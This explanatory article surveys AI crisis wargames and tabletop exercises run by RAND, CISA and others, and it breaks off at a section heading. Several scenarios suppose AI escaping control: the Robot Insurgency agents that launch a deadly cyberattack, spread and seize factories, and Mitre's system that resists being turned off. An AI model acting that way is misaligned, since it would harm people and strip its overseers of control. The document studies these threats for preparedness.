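# Government and Think-Tank Wargames of AGI Emergence and AI Crises

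## What is an AI crisis exercise, and who runs them?

An AI crisis exercise is a rehearsal in which officials, experts or executives respond to a fictional emergency that advanced artificial intelligence has caused or made worse. The emergency might be a cyberattack nobody can trace, a virus designed with an AI model's help, or a company's announcement that its newest system can do any desk job as well as a person. The players discuss the news and recommend what a president or cabinet should do next. Think tanks run most of the exercises that have left a public record. Government bodies in the United States, Britain and Canada have organised others, alone or with partners.

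### The vocabulary

A wargame is a simulation in which people make decisions for opposing sides or institutions and face the consequences. In autumn 2025 the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, ran one in a Washington conference room, where political staffers and China specialists played Chinese generals in a crisis over Taiwan. A journalist who took part describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*.

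A tabletop exercise takes less setup than a wargame. Participants talk through their response to a scripted crisis, and nobody operates a real system. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyberdefence, gathered more than 50 AI experts from government and industry in a Microsoft building in Virginia. According to CISA, they spent four hours on a simulated security incident involving an AI-enabled system. In everyday use, the two terms overlap. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) uses "war game" in its headline and "tabletop exercise" in the line beneath it for the same session.

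Most exercises proceed in turns, which are rounds in which the players receive new information and must recommend action. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pair of turns from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation with a long history in defence policy. In the first, an unknown attacker has killed 26 people in Los Angeles with a cyberattack. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) launched the attack and that no one controls them.

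Afterwards the organisers may write an after-action report, which describes what happened and what should change. RAND's reports combine notes from several runs of one scenario, so they mostly record what recurred with different participants. A common recommendation is to write a playbook, a plan that sets out in advance who does what in a given kind of incident. CISA's planned AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, for instance, covers how agencies, companies and foreign partners should work together when an AI system is at the centre of a cyber incident.

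Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Scenario writers tend to invent one. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) used FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model with government backing that criminals exploit for cyberattacks, in the three European exercises covered in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the second turn, a competing model appears with the same abilities and few safety limits. It is open-weight, which means anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that make it work) and its developer can no longer withdraw it. Ministers can put pressure on the company behind FlowGPT, but pressure on the competitor's developer achieves very little once thousands of people hold copies of its model.

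Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define. Here it means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people, but specialists dispute the definition. Smith and colleagues mention one version that requires human-level performance on every intellectual task, and others based on how quickly a system could reach superhuman ability. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) requires only that AI match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee to suppose that an AI laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones. How the government would respond is a serious question whether or not such a model counts as AGI, which is roughly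 how exercise designers manage without a settled definition.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Mitre's extreme case is a system whose objectives give it a reason to resist being turned off. In another example, RAND's Robot Insurgency, AI agents spread through digital systems worldwide and start taking over factories, and nobody knows why.

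### What an exercise is for

Some exercises train the people who take part. In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had members of Congress weigh responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. This gave the lawmakers practice at a choice they may one day face with less time to think.

Other exercises test a plan. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* covers two sessions. In the second, the agency tested a draft of its playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. Such a test can reveal a clear failure, for example that two agencies each expected the other to call the company.

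An exercise can also explore a problem for which no plan exists, as most AGI exercises do. Smith and colleagues take their rationale from an older essay by the policy scholar Edward Parson, who argued that a game is useful when people do not yet know which factors matter in a problem or how those factors affect one another. RAND's designers therefore watch for questions players cannot answer, capabilities they wish they had, and playbooks they need but lack. A session that ends in disagreement is still useful, because the disagreement points to something researchers could study before a real crisis.

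Cyber agencies mostly use exercises to train and test, but CISA's stated objectives also included exploring what information companies and governments could share after an AI incident, a question that was far from settled in 2024.

The purpose of an exercise limits what can be concluded from it. An exercise that tests a plan can give some evidence that the plan works. An exploratory game cannot show how a government would perform or which policy is best. Girven, who works on the RAND programme, described its goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and RAND's researchers have put off judging which policies are best until they can compare more runs.

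### From 2024 to late 2026

RAND started its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023, according to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. For the initiative's exercises, RAND adapted its own Day After exercise format, and the AGI version takes about two hours. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes earlier exercises in this format, first on nuclear proliferation and then on attacks against information systems.

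In June 2024, CISA ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The agency did not disclose the simulated incident at the time, which is its standard practice according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), but it has since posted the scenario online. A month after the exercise, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether the federal government could detect and respond to AI-related threats. It drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, and loss of control was one of its three risk scenarios.

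Exercises became more frequent in 2025. At that year's Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of leaders and defence officials, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers) held a tabletop exercise on AI and the life sciences. It was the fifth in a joint series on biological threats, and the organisation published its report in December (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2025). In March, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held the workshop that informed *AI National Security Scenarios*. RAND began its Robot Insurgency runs that spring. Girven reported that by autumn the programme had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours.

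RAND published its first after-action report on these games, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), in October 2025. In that scenario, China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and an American company then claims to have reached it already. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) followed in April 2026 and covers a pandemic that begins when an AI-generated virus accidentally escapes. The European report and the CSIS session for lawmakers came in July.

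Two news reports from October 2026 suggest that the practice is still spreading. *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered another exercise, about cyberattacks that put pressure on Taiwan without starting a war. Two days later, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that the AI industry was making its own worst-case preparations.

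The table lists the main exercises. Much of this work is closed to outsiders, so the last column shows what organisers or journalists have released.

| Organiser | Date | Crisis | Players | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and industry partners | June 2024, with a later second session | Security incident involving an AI-enabled system | AI experts from agencies and companies; infrastructure operators | Press release, web page and first scenario |
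| Nuclear Threat Initiative and Munich Security Conference | February 2025 | Biological threat involving AI | Senior figures from government, industry and civil society | Report, December 2025 |
| CIGI and Privy Council Office | March 2025 | Several AI futures, including AGI | Invited workshop participants | Workshop report |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | Six runs before October 2025 | Chinese AGI programme; US company claims AGI | Participants advising the US President | Report by Predd and colleagues, October 2025 |
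| RAND, Robot Insurgency | Four runs from spring 2025 | Cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents | Current and former US officials; analysts | Report by Smith and colleagues, October 2025 |
| Hoover Institution | Autumn 2025 | Taiwan crisis with AI-enabled defences | Political staffers and China specialists | A player's article |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | Ten runs before April 2026 | Pandemic from an AI-generated virus | 119 officials, analysts and subject experts | Report by Shenk and colleagues, April 2026 |
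| RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute | Three sessions before July 2026 | Criminal use of a frontier model, then of an open-weight one | Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France | Report by Shamir and colleagues, July 2026 |
| CSIS | July 2026 | AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks during a Taiwan crisis | Members of Congress | Press report |

RAND or its European arm was involved in four of the table's nine entries, so much of what outsiders know reflects one organisation's methods. RAND funds this work from its own income and philanthropic gifts. Outsiders also see only a small share of the exercises. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds of simulations, while the three American after-action reports in the table cover a total of twenty.

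### Why rehearse?

The usual case for these exercises is that the US government will probably develop AGI policy mainly in response to crises and specific incidents, rather than ahead of time. Joel Predd of RAND made this claim in *Riding the Coming Wave*, a 2025 paper that called for AGI contingency plans. Smith and colleagues explain that this is likely because AGI's effects could be very large, but nobody can specify in advance what form they will take. Officials can still prepare for such crises, and a game is a cheap way to find out what they would need.

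History offers some support. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad before the September 11 attacks, and that Barack Obama was trying to pull out of the Middle East when revolutions across the Arab world drew the country back in. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then ended the Biden administration's hope of stable relations with Moscow. In each case, they argue, policymakers could see many of the underlying forces but had mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. But these are all cases in which a crisis upset existing plans. Crises that good policy prevented leave much less of a trace, so we cannot judge from these examples how often acting early works.

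In Senate testimony that draws on a February 2025 paper he wrote with Predd, Mitre named five problems AGI could create. It might give one country a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to strike back. It might shift the balance of power more slowly, in favour of whichever states adopt it best. It might help nonexperts build dangerous weapons, or become an independent actor that escapes human direction. The race to build it might also cause a war, because rivals act on what they believe about each other's progress. Among the exercises, Viral Uplift corresponds to the dangerous weapons, Robot Insurgency to the independent actor, and Two Moonshots to the race. Mitre also told the senators that for contingencies like loss of control the government should "think that through in advance and have plans ready". *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber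 Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), another RAND study, recommended more wargaming of AI-enabled cyberattacks in particular.

If AGI is too uncertain to legislate for, it should also be too uncertain to script in an exercise, and a government could end up well prepared for the wrong emergency. RAND partly addresses this problem by running many different scenarios and looking for no-regret actions, which are steps worth taking whichever explanation of a crisis proves right. For example, better protection for water and power systems would help against a hostile state, a criminal gang or a runaway program. More specific plans will still be useful only if the real crisis resembles the imagined one.

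The argument about time is stronger. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a common finding of the centre's research is that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. Accepting this doesn't require a view on when AGI will come or whether legislators will act first. In Robot Insurgency, players learn that AI agents are loose one week after the first attack, and no government could recruit a team of AI analysts and agree terms with the companies in that time.

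## How does RAND run a "Day After AGI" exercise?

RAND stages a two-hour meeting to find out what a government would need during an AI crisis. Ten to sixteen people arrive with no preparation, hear about a crisis and work out what to recommend to the President. RAND runs the sessions through its Infinite Potential platform, which it also uses to bring them to outside groups. It keeps them short because busy officials can spare two hours more easily than two days, and because it wants to put each scenario in front of many different groups, since nobody yet knows which kinds of expertise an AGI crisis would call for.

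### Inside a session

In the four Robot Insurgency runs that Smith and colleagues describe, the players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council that prepares recommendations for the President. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who had called the meeting. RAND asks for only light role-play. Someone playing the Treasury Secretary, for example, should look after the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate any real Secretary. Some other groups skip the roles and speak from their own experience. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues had 15 to 20 officials act as a national cabinet.

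The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. Apart from the scenario's events, players should assume that technology and world politics look much as they do now and that today's vulnerabilities remain. RAND chose a near date because AI is improving so quickly that a crisis could come soon. The near date also stops players from assuming that some new agency will have solved the problem by then. The drawback is that scenarios become outdated quickly. Robot Insurgency, which RAND first ran in spring 2025, is set in late 2025 or early 2026, a period that has already passed.

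Turn 1 starts with a briefing in which the players receive intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and a subject-matter expert explains the events and takes questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the United States should try to achieve, what it could do, and what might follow from each choice. The scenario includes courses of action prepared by the players' fictional staffs, so players don't have to invent every option themselves. In Robot Insurgency, for instance, the government is already weighing military action against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems. The prepared options save time, but they also give RAND's writers some influence over what the players recommend.

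In turn 2 the crisis usually gets worse, though sometimes it goes in an unexpected direction instead. In Two Moonshots, the American company claims in this turn to have reached AGI and asks for government support. The expert briefs the players again, and they discuss what to recommend now. At the end, the facilitator asks them to judge their turn 1 advice by what they have since learned.

Some sessions also include backcasting, in which players work backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it or limited the damage. This can be a useful check on ideas that sounded good under pressure. Players in all four Robot Insurgency runs wanted a way to shut down infected machines. When two of the groups considered how a government would get shutdown switches into products beforehand, they raised concerns about security and civil rights, and doubted whether officials could work with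 so many manufacturers.

### Where the format comes from

RAND first used the "Day After" method to study the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises for the US Air Force. The scenarios covered the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an American ally in Korea, and a nuclear conflict in South Asia. 239 people took part in at least one exercise. They worked in teams of 6 to 12, playing advisers who were meeting just before the President joined them.

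Each of these exercises had three steps. On "The Day Of", something changed the nuclear balance, such as a country threatening to use a new weapon. "The Day After" took place after someone had used one. The teams then went back months or years to "The Day Before" and considered which policies, adopted now, would make the crisis less likely or less harmful. At every step, they wrote a decision memo to the President.

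The AGI sessions keep the two crisis steps as turns, but they keep "The Day Before" only as the optional backcasting discussion. That is a real loss for a programme about preparation, because "The Day Before" is when players think directly about what to do before a crisis. Analysts can still infer what preparation players would have wanted from what they lacked during the crisis, but then the players can't object that a proposal is too expensive or unworkable.

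Millot and colleagues also explain why they chose this kind of exercise over other methods. A literature review would have covered only people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They rejected a questionnaire because they had no way to draw a random sample, the answers would have depended heavily on the wording, and percentages would have made the results look more precise than they were. They also decided against a two-sided game, with one team playing the United States and another a new nuclear power, because each game might have developed differently, making the teams hard to compare, and running the games would have distracted the researchers from watching the players.

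RAND writes both turns of its AGI sessions in advance, so every group faces nearly the same turn 2 whatever it recommended in turn 1. This lets analysts compare how different groups handle the same problem. But the players never find out whether their advice would have worked, and no thinking opponent tries to exploit their mistakes.

In 1995 RAND reused the method for the Defense Department to study attacks on the computer networks behind power, finance and air traffic. The team considered four scenarios, including a Chinese operation against Taiwan, and settled on a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia, mainly because senior players would find it credible. The team ran the exercise six times, starting with RAND's own staff and working up to four-star officers and chief executives. More than 170 people took part, and the designers revised the scenario as they went.

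Over the course of an exercise, most of these groups came to see the threat as more serious. The RAND team had noticed the same change in its own thinking and attributed it to the number of hard problems the subject contained. That may be right, but the designers also acknowledged deliberately packing high-end versions of the cyber threats they had found into one short period. A script like that would probably alarm players even if the real danger were modest. Likewise, if players leave an AGI exercise more worried about AI than when they arrived, that is weak evidence about the risk itself.

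Smith and colleagues say the older method inspired them. For a fuller account, they refer readers to chapter 12 of *New Challenges, New Tools for Defense Decisionmaking*, a 2003 RAND book edited by Johnson, Libicki and Treverton.

### From notes to findings

During an AGI session, a dedicated notetaker listens for the open questions, missing capabilities and missing playbooks that RAND wants to identify, including those the players only imply. For example, if players keep asking who launched an attack, the notetaker can record a need for faster attribution (working out who or what caused the attack), even if nobody proposes spending money on it. However, two notetakers might infer different needs from the same discussion.

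RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes across runs and identify the judgments that the players' advice depended on. They turn unresolved issues into questions for intelligence agencies or researchers and treat missing capabilities as candidates for investment. The four Robot Insurgency runs produced seven key issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks.

Not every group raised every item on these lists, and Smith and colleagues usually give the number of runs in which a point came up. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China, a private line between the governments, while only two groups discussed how the public would react. In the detailed list, Smith and colleagues attribute the need for secure communications to a single group, but in the summary at the front of the report they write that "many participants" thought secure communications necessary.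 Both statements could be true, but someone who reads only the summary will probably assume broader agreement than the detailed findings support.

The method is most useful for showing how players' advice depends on their beliefs. In the Two Moonshots runs, according to Predd and colleagues, players who expected the first country to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive American response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. A government should therefore find out how long a first mover's advantage would last. This conclusion holds even if the players weren't typical of Washington, because it requires only that sensible people hold both views and that the views lead to different policies.

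The runs can't show how likely a real government is to choose a given policy. If three groups out of four recommended talking to Beijing, that would not mean a real cabinet had a 75 percent chance of doing so. RAND picks its players for their careers and knowledge, and the mix of seniority varied a lot between runs. The designers also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its courses of action as they gained experience, so even groups playing that scenario didn't all face exactly the same choices. In 1993, Millot and colleagues made no claim to statistical relevance, but believed they had found the schools of thought that would dominate the debate in Washington.

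RAND wants to run each scenario more times before it judges policies. The extra runs will help separate common reactions from the quirks of one group, but they won't correct for the choice of players. Even a hundred runs with the same sort of players would only give a very precise picture of what that sort of player recommends.

Smith and colleagues have another plan that seems more promising. Future Robot Insurgency runs might include a new capability, such as quick attribution of the attack or better-protected infrastructure. RAND could then see whether it changes what players recommend, or whether they get stuck on something else. Players might also criticise a draft playbook. A fair comparison would require the groups with and without the new capability to be otherwise similar, which the first four groups were not.

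### How much RAND has run

The 52 runs Girven reported in October 2025 took place over about a year, or roughly one a week. He also reported 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 27 per run, or about 13 players for two hours each. That is consistent with the Robot Insurgency runs, which had 11 to 14 players, and with Viral Uplift, which averaged just under 12. But the 52 runs were spread over nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each, which is a thin basis for judging policies.

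RAND ran the "hundreds" of simulations in its later count for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. If "hundreds" means at least 200, RAND has added some 150 in little more than a year, about three times its earlier pace. But the larger figure may also include kinds of simulation that Girven did not count.

The largest and newest published set of runs appears in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), which RAND released on 16 November. The report combines observations from 26 games about severe economic disruption from AI. It considers a period in which public trust in institutions, the economy and technical control of AI might all break down, and lists the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players thought such a period would require. It draws on an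 average of 13 runs per scenario, a broader base than the earlier reports had. Adding the 20 runs of Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift brings the number with a published analysis to at least 46, less than a quarter of 200.

Sytsma also partly delivers the synthesis across scenarios that Girven promised in 2025. But both scenarios concern economic disruption, so we should expect players to ask for some of the same things. The case for buying a capability now would be much stronger if players wanted it in a pandemic, a cyberattack and an economic collapse.

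The 1993 nuclear study used four scenarios, and any one of them alone would have made the players look either cautious or interventionist. In the Soviet and South Asian scenarios, most players leaned towards staying out. In the Middle Eastern and Korean ones, the dominant view favoured military engagement, with a strong preference against relying on nuclear weapons. Millot and colleagues linked the difference to whether players saw vital American interests at risk.

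RAND has also started to combine exercises with other kinds of evidence. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on observations from five tabletop exercises, a literature review, and interviews with people in business and civil society. It concludes that groups outside government could take on part of the work of managing AI risks. For example, large customers and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business, and unions and employers could plan for workers who lose their jobs. The interviews matter because a player can easily assign a task to insurers, but someone who works in business has a better idea of whether insurers would do it.

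## What do players advise when AGI is announced?

When a company tells the US government that it has built AGI, officials must first decide whether to believe it. RAND's Two Moonshots scenario gave six groups that problem. Players across the runs wanted the government to have better ways to check such claims and deal with the companies that make them. They disagreed about whether the United States should race China or seek an understanding with it. Their views depended mainly on how long they thought the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage, and how dangerous they thought AGI would be to everyone.

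### The two moonshots

In turn 1, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion "moonshot" programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Predd and colleagues describe this as an intelligence finding, but in Girven's shorter account China announces the programme. Officials in a real crisis would interpret the two differently. A secret decision is better evidence that the leaders mean it, provided the intelligence is right, because a government that announces a programme may be exaggerating to impress its rivals.

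In turn 2, a leading American company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and it asks for direct government support. Until then the players have been worrying about losing a race. The company may now have won that race, or it may be using the fear of China to get government help.

### Are the claims true?

Players had to judge two technical claims. China's timetable implied that $200 billion and a year would be enough. Good intelligence could confirm that Beijing had approved the plan without showing that it would work. The company made its claim explicitly, and American officials could ask to test the system. But they couldn't simply take the company's word, because it wanted something from them.

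Testing would have to settle whether the system reached the threshold and whether reaching it means the system is AGI. A system that beats experts on a long list of written problems might still fail at running a laboratory for a month, and people who define AGI differently would disagree about whether that failure disqualifies it.

Whether China is in this race is also debatable. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) considers how far China is pursuing AGI rather than promoting the use of less capable systems. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If that is right, China could have an AGI programme that does not aim at permanent dominance.

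### What is holding the companies back?

Players then debated which bottlenecks were slowing AI companies. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw opportunities to give AI laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

These measures would work at different speeds. If China is a year from AGI, a power station that takes three years to build won't affect the outcome, however quickly officials approve it. Opening government data could help within weeks, but training a model on secrets would make it a much more attractive target for spies. If the bottleneck is a missing scientific idea, none of these measures will help much.

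The same diagnosis applies to China. The $200 billion is more alarming if Chinese laboratories mainly lack money than if they mainly lack advanced chips that they can't buy at any price. So to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic, players first needed a view on what makes AI progress fast or slow.

### The case for racing

Players also discussed how exactly a Chinese AGI would endanger the United States. A Chinese lead in AI for cyberattacks, for example, would be a different problem from faster Chinese economic growth. Much of their advice then depended on whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. For those who believed it would, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

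1. The first country to build AGI gains an advantage that its rivals can't later undo.
2. Falling a few months behind could therefore cost the United States its position for good.
3. That would be worse than a period of higher tension with China.
4. The President should therefore consider steps that speed up American development or hold back China's, even if they make conflict more likely.
5. Those steps have to begin before the government's normal procedures would finish.

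Predd and colleagues report that players' views of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered options that could undermine "strategic and crisis stability". In a stable rivalry, neither government thinks it would gain by attacking first. An American effort to sabotage Chinese data centres, for instance, might slow China down but would give Beijing a reason to retaliate, or to act first next time.

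The best argument for racing is that the government may not get proof that the leader's advantage is permanent until it is too late to act. AGI could do AI research itself, so the leading country might pull further ahead every month. An unnecessary race would waste money and damage relations with China, but a country can recover from both.

Outside the games, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that works on technology and national security, recommended something similar in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*. It wanted the government to fund several AGI moonshots at once to acquire AGI for national security. It argued that the country could afford more than one attempt because AGI isn't purely a matter of hardware, and that trying different approaches would improve the odds of success.

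### The case for an understanding with China

The argument about irreversible mistakes also supports the opposite advice. Players who gave more weight to safety thought that the worst outcome might come from AGI itself, whoever built it. Their reasoning can be set out in the same way:

1. An AGI that nobody can control would endanger Americans even if an American company built it.
2. A race gives developers less time to make their systems safe.
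3. The United States can't end the race alone, because China might carry on.
4. It should therefore seek an understanding with China.
5. China will want something in return, so the United States should be willing to give up part of its lead.

A country that comes second can still bargain, build defences and try to catch up, but one that loses control of a very capable system may have no second chance. Turn 2 arguably strengthens this case because, if the American company's claim is true, the United States has more to offer China now than it will once China catches up.

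AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most developed version of this position, and it goes well beyond anything Predd and colleagues attribute to the players. It recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries would also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a term modelled on nuclear deterrence. The same forecasters had earlier predicted that the present race would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and if either is likely, a lead of a few months is worth very little.

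The main difficulty is checking that China keeps to the agreement. A government that can't tell whether a company in California has built AGI will find it much harder to tell whether a secret project in China has stopped. The AI Futures Project evidently recognizes this, since it has separate supplements on verification and on covert AI projects.

Talks with China now look more realistic than they did when RAND published the Two Moonshots report in October 2025. CNAS judged in August 2026 that the prospects for AI diplomacy had improved since the US and Chinese leaders discussed the subject in Beijing in May. jacquesthibs recounts that after the leaders met again in November, President Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting gives few details. The safety-minded players were prepared to give up some of their lead, but guardrails could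 be modest and wouldn't necessarily require that of either country.

### What would settle the argument?

A simple calculation shows how two sensible advisers can reach opposite conclusions. Let *p* be the probability that being first brings a lasting advantage, and *V* the value of that advantage. Let *q* be the amount by which racing raises America's chance of being first. On the other side, let *r* be the amount by which racing raises the chance of a catastrophe that hurts everyone, and *L* the loss if it happens. Racing is then the better advice when

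*p* × *q* × *V* > *r* × *L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the chance of being first by 20 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 2 points, and that the catastrophe would be five times as bad as a lasting advantage would be good. Racing is then worthwhile only if *p*, the chance that being first brings a lasting advantage, is above 50 percent. Two advisers who agree about everything else should therefore give opposite advice if one puts *p* at 70 percent and the other at 30 percent. If racing instead raised the chance of catastrophe by 4 points, it would not be worthwhile at any value of *p*, and their disagreement about the first-mover advantage would no longer affect the decision.

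The players' request for a quick way to assess the first-mover advantage was sensible, but a good answer would settle whether to race for only some of them. A player who thinks racing is very dangerous would also need evidence about safety before changing their mind.

The calculation leaves out China's reaction. Analysts often describe arms races as a prisoner's dilemma, as RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* does. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both race than if neither does. A promise to hold back is hard to trust because each side would gain by breaking it. But if both governments come to think racing is dangerous enough, each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does, and reliable inspection could be enough to keep them both to an agreement.

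Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an all-out race driven by belief in a lasting advantage poses serious risks to American security. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so as to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Their proposal draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, when missiles that could survive a surprise attack made one much less tempting. Resilience appeals to both camps because it doesn't require the United States to slow down or to trust China. However, it would be little help if the first AGI produced a weapon that no defence could withstand.

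Two of the Two Moonshots researchers have since looked for common ground. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people will need a way of living with AI that leaves them meaningful control over their lives, that building that way of life will take enough stability between rival powers, and that the two conditions depend on each other. On that view, advisers who worry about China and advisers who worry about AI are each working on half of the same problem. This framing helps with long-term strategy, but a President who has to answer the company this week would still have to choose between the two groups' advice.

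### How much time is left?

Players' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. If AGI means a system that can do most office work, companies and armies would probably need months or years to put it to use, which leaves time for agencies to study the claim and for Congress to vote on funding. If it means a system that quickly designs better versions of itself, even a few weeks might be too long to wait.

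Predd and colleagues note that the more aggressive responses would require bypassing the government's traditional processes. This is risky when nobody has confirmed the company's claim. Normal procedures are slow partly because they give lawyers, intelligence analysts and other departments a chance to object, and one of them might notice that the company's test was flawed. It would be safer to agree on a faster procedure beforehand, including which checks officials may never skip.

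### What players wanted built

Above all, players wanted the government to understand what was happening in frontier AI, both in the United States and abroad. The government would need people who can test a model, judge a foreign programme and explain the results to a President within days. This seems worth doing under almost any policy, since officials need to know whether China is really close if they want to race, or whether it is complying if they want an agreement.

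Players also wanted a framework for dealing with advanced AI companies. Predd and colleagues say it could create opportunities for collaboration as the technology becomes more powerful. In turn 2, the company asks for help, and the government must decide what to offer and what to demand in return. It might offer electricity, data or protection from spies, and ask for access to the model or a say in its release. If officials work out these terms only after the announcement, they will be negotiating with a company that knows far more about its system than they do and can cite competition with China whenever they hesitate.

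Girven's account of the six runs adds two needs: rapid analysis of AI threats and the ability to act on compressed timescales. Neither would be cheap to keep ready for a crisis that might never come, and players in a two-hour game can ask for capabilities without having to fund them. Chorev and Predd argue for starting anyway. They expect some ideas that seem unnecessary today to look urgent in hindsight, and they think events could force a decision this decade, possibly during the current presidential term.

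### What business and civil society worry about

The Two Moonshots discussions were mostly about who gets AGI first. RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario belongs to a group of games about how AGI might affect the economy and society. Sytsma and three RAND colleagues combine its results with those of a second scenario, Economic Crisis. The 26 games ran between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society.

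In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. Overall, the report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. It also raises concerns about social legitimacy, which roughly means that people accept the institutions making the decisions even when the decisions hurt them.

Winning the race would not solve these problems and could make them worse. Suppose the company in Two Moonshots really has AGI, and the government helps it expand as fast as possible. A security official would see that the United States has kept its lead, but an accountant replaced by AGI would have lost her job to an American product that her own government supported. She may reasonably ask who now gets the money that used to pay her salary, and hearing that the United States beat China is unlikely to satisfy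 her. The report's concern that AGI could concentrate power also raises the question of who shares in the gains.

Public communication also becomes harder, because a government backing the company has an interest in saying that all is well, and some people won't believe it. Cibralic and colleagues suggest that employers, unions, charities, professional bodies and community organisations could provide credible information about AI's risks and benefits. They also want these groups to invest in retraining and help local areas withstand AI-related shocks. Union members may well believe their union over a cabinet minister about which jobs are at risk, though the union has its own interests.

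Some of Cibralic and colleagues' proposals would also help with the problem the security players faced. They want companies that develop frontier AI to have separate risk teams, formal routes for escalating concerns, and documented arguments that their systems are safe. For smaller firms that only use AI, they suggest a simpler minimum: a responsible executive, a list of where the firm uses AI, a quick sorting of those uses by risk, and a way for people to override the AI in important decisions. An official checking a claim of AGI would learn much more from a company that already kept such records than from one that started after the announcement.

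The games differed in their scenarios as well as their players, so the results don't show that security officials neglect workers or that civil society neglects China. People who have just read an intelligence report about a Chinese moonshot will naturally talk about China, and people in a game about economic disruption will talk about jobs. RAND could separate the two effects by giving Two Moonshots to a group of union leaders, employers and charity directors. If they also spent the two hours discussing how to beat or bargain with Beijing, the scenario would explain most of the difference.

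## What do players do about AI agents that no one controls?

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, players had to respond to a deadly cyberattack before they knew who or what was behind it. They found that the best response to a Chinese attack would ruin the best response to a runaway AI, and vice versa. In turn 2, they learned that AI agents had acted on their own. This made the diplomatic choice easier, but players still had to stop the agents. According to Smith and colleagues, many players thought this might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far.

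### The attack

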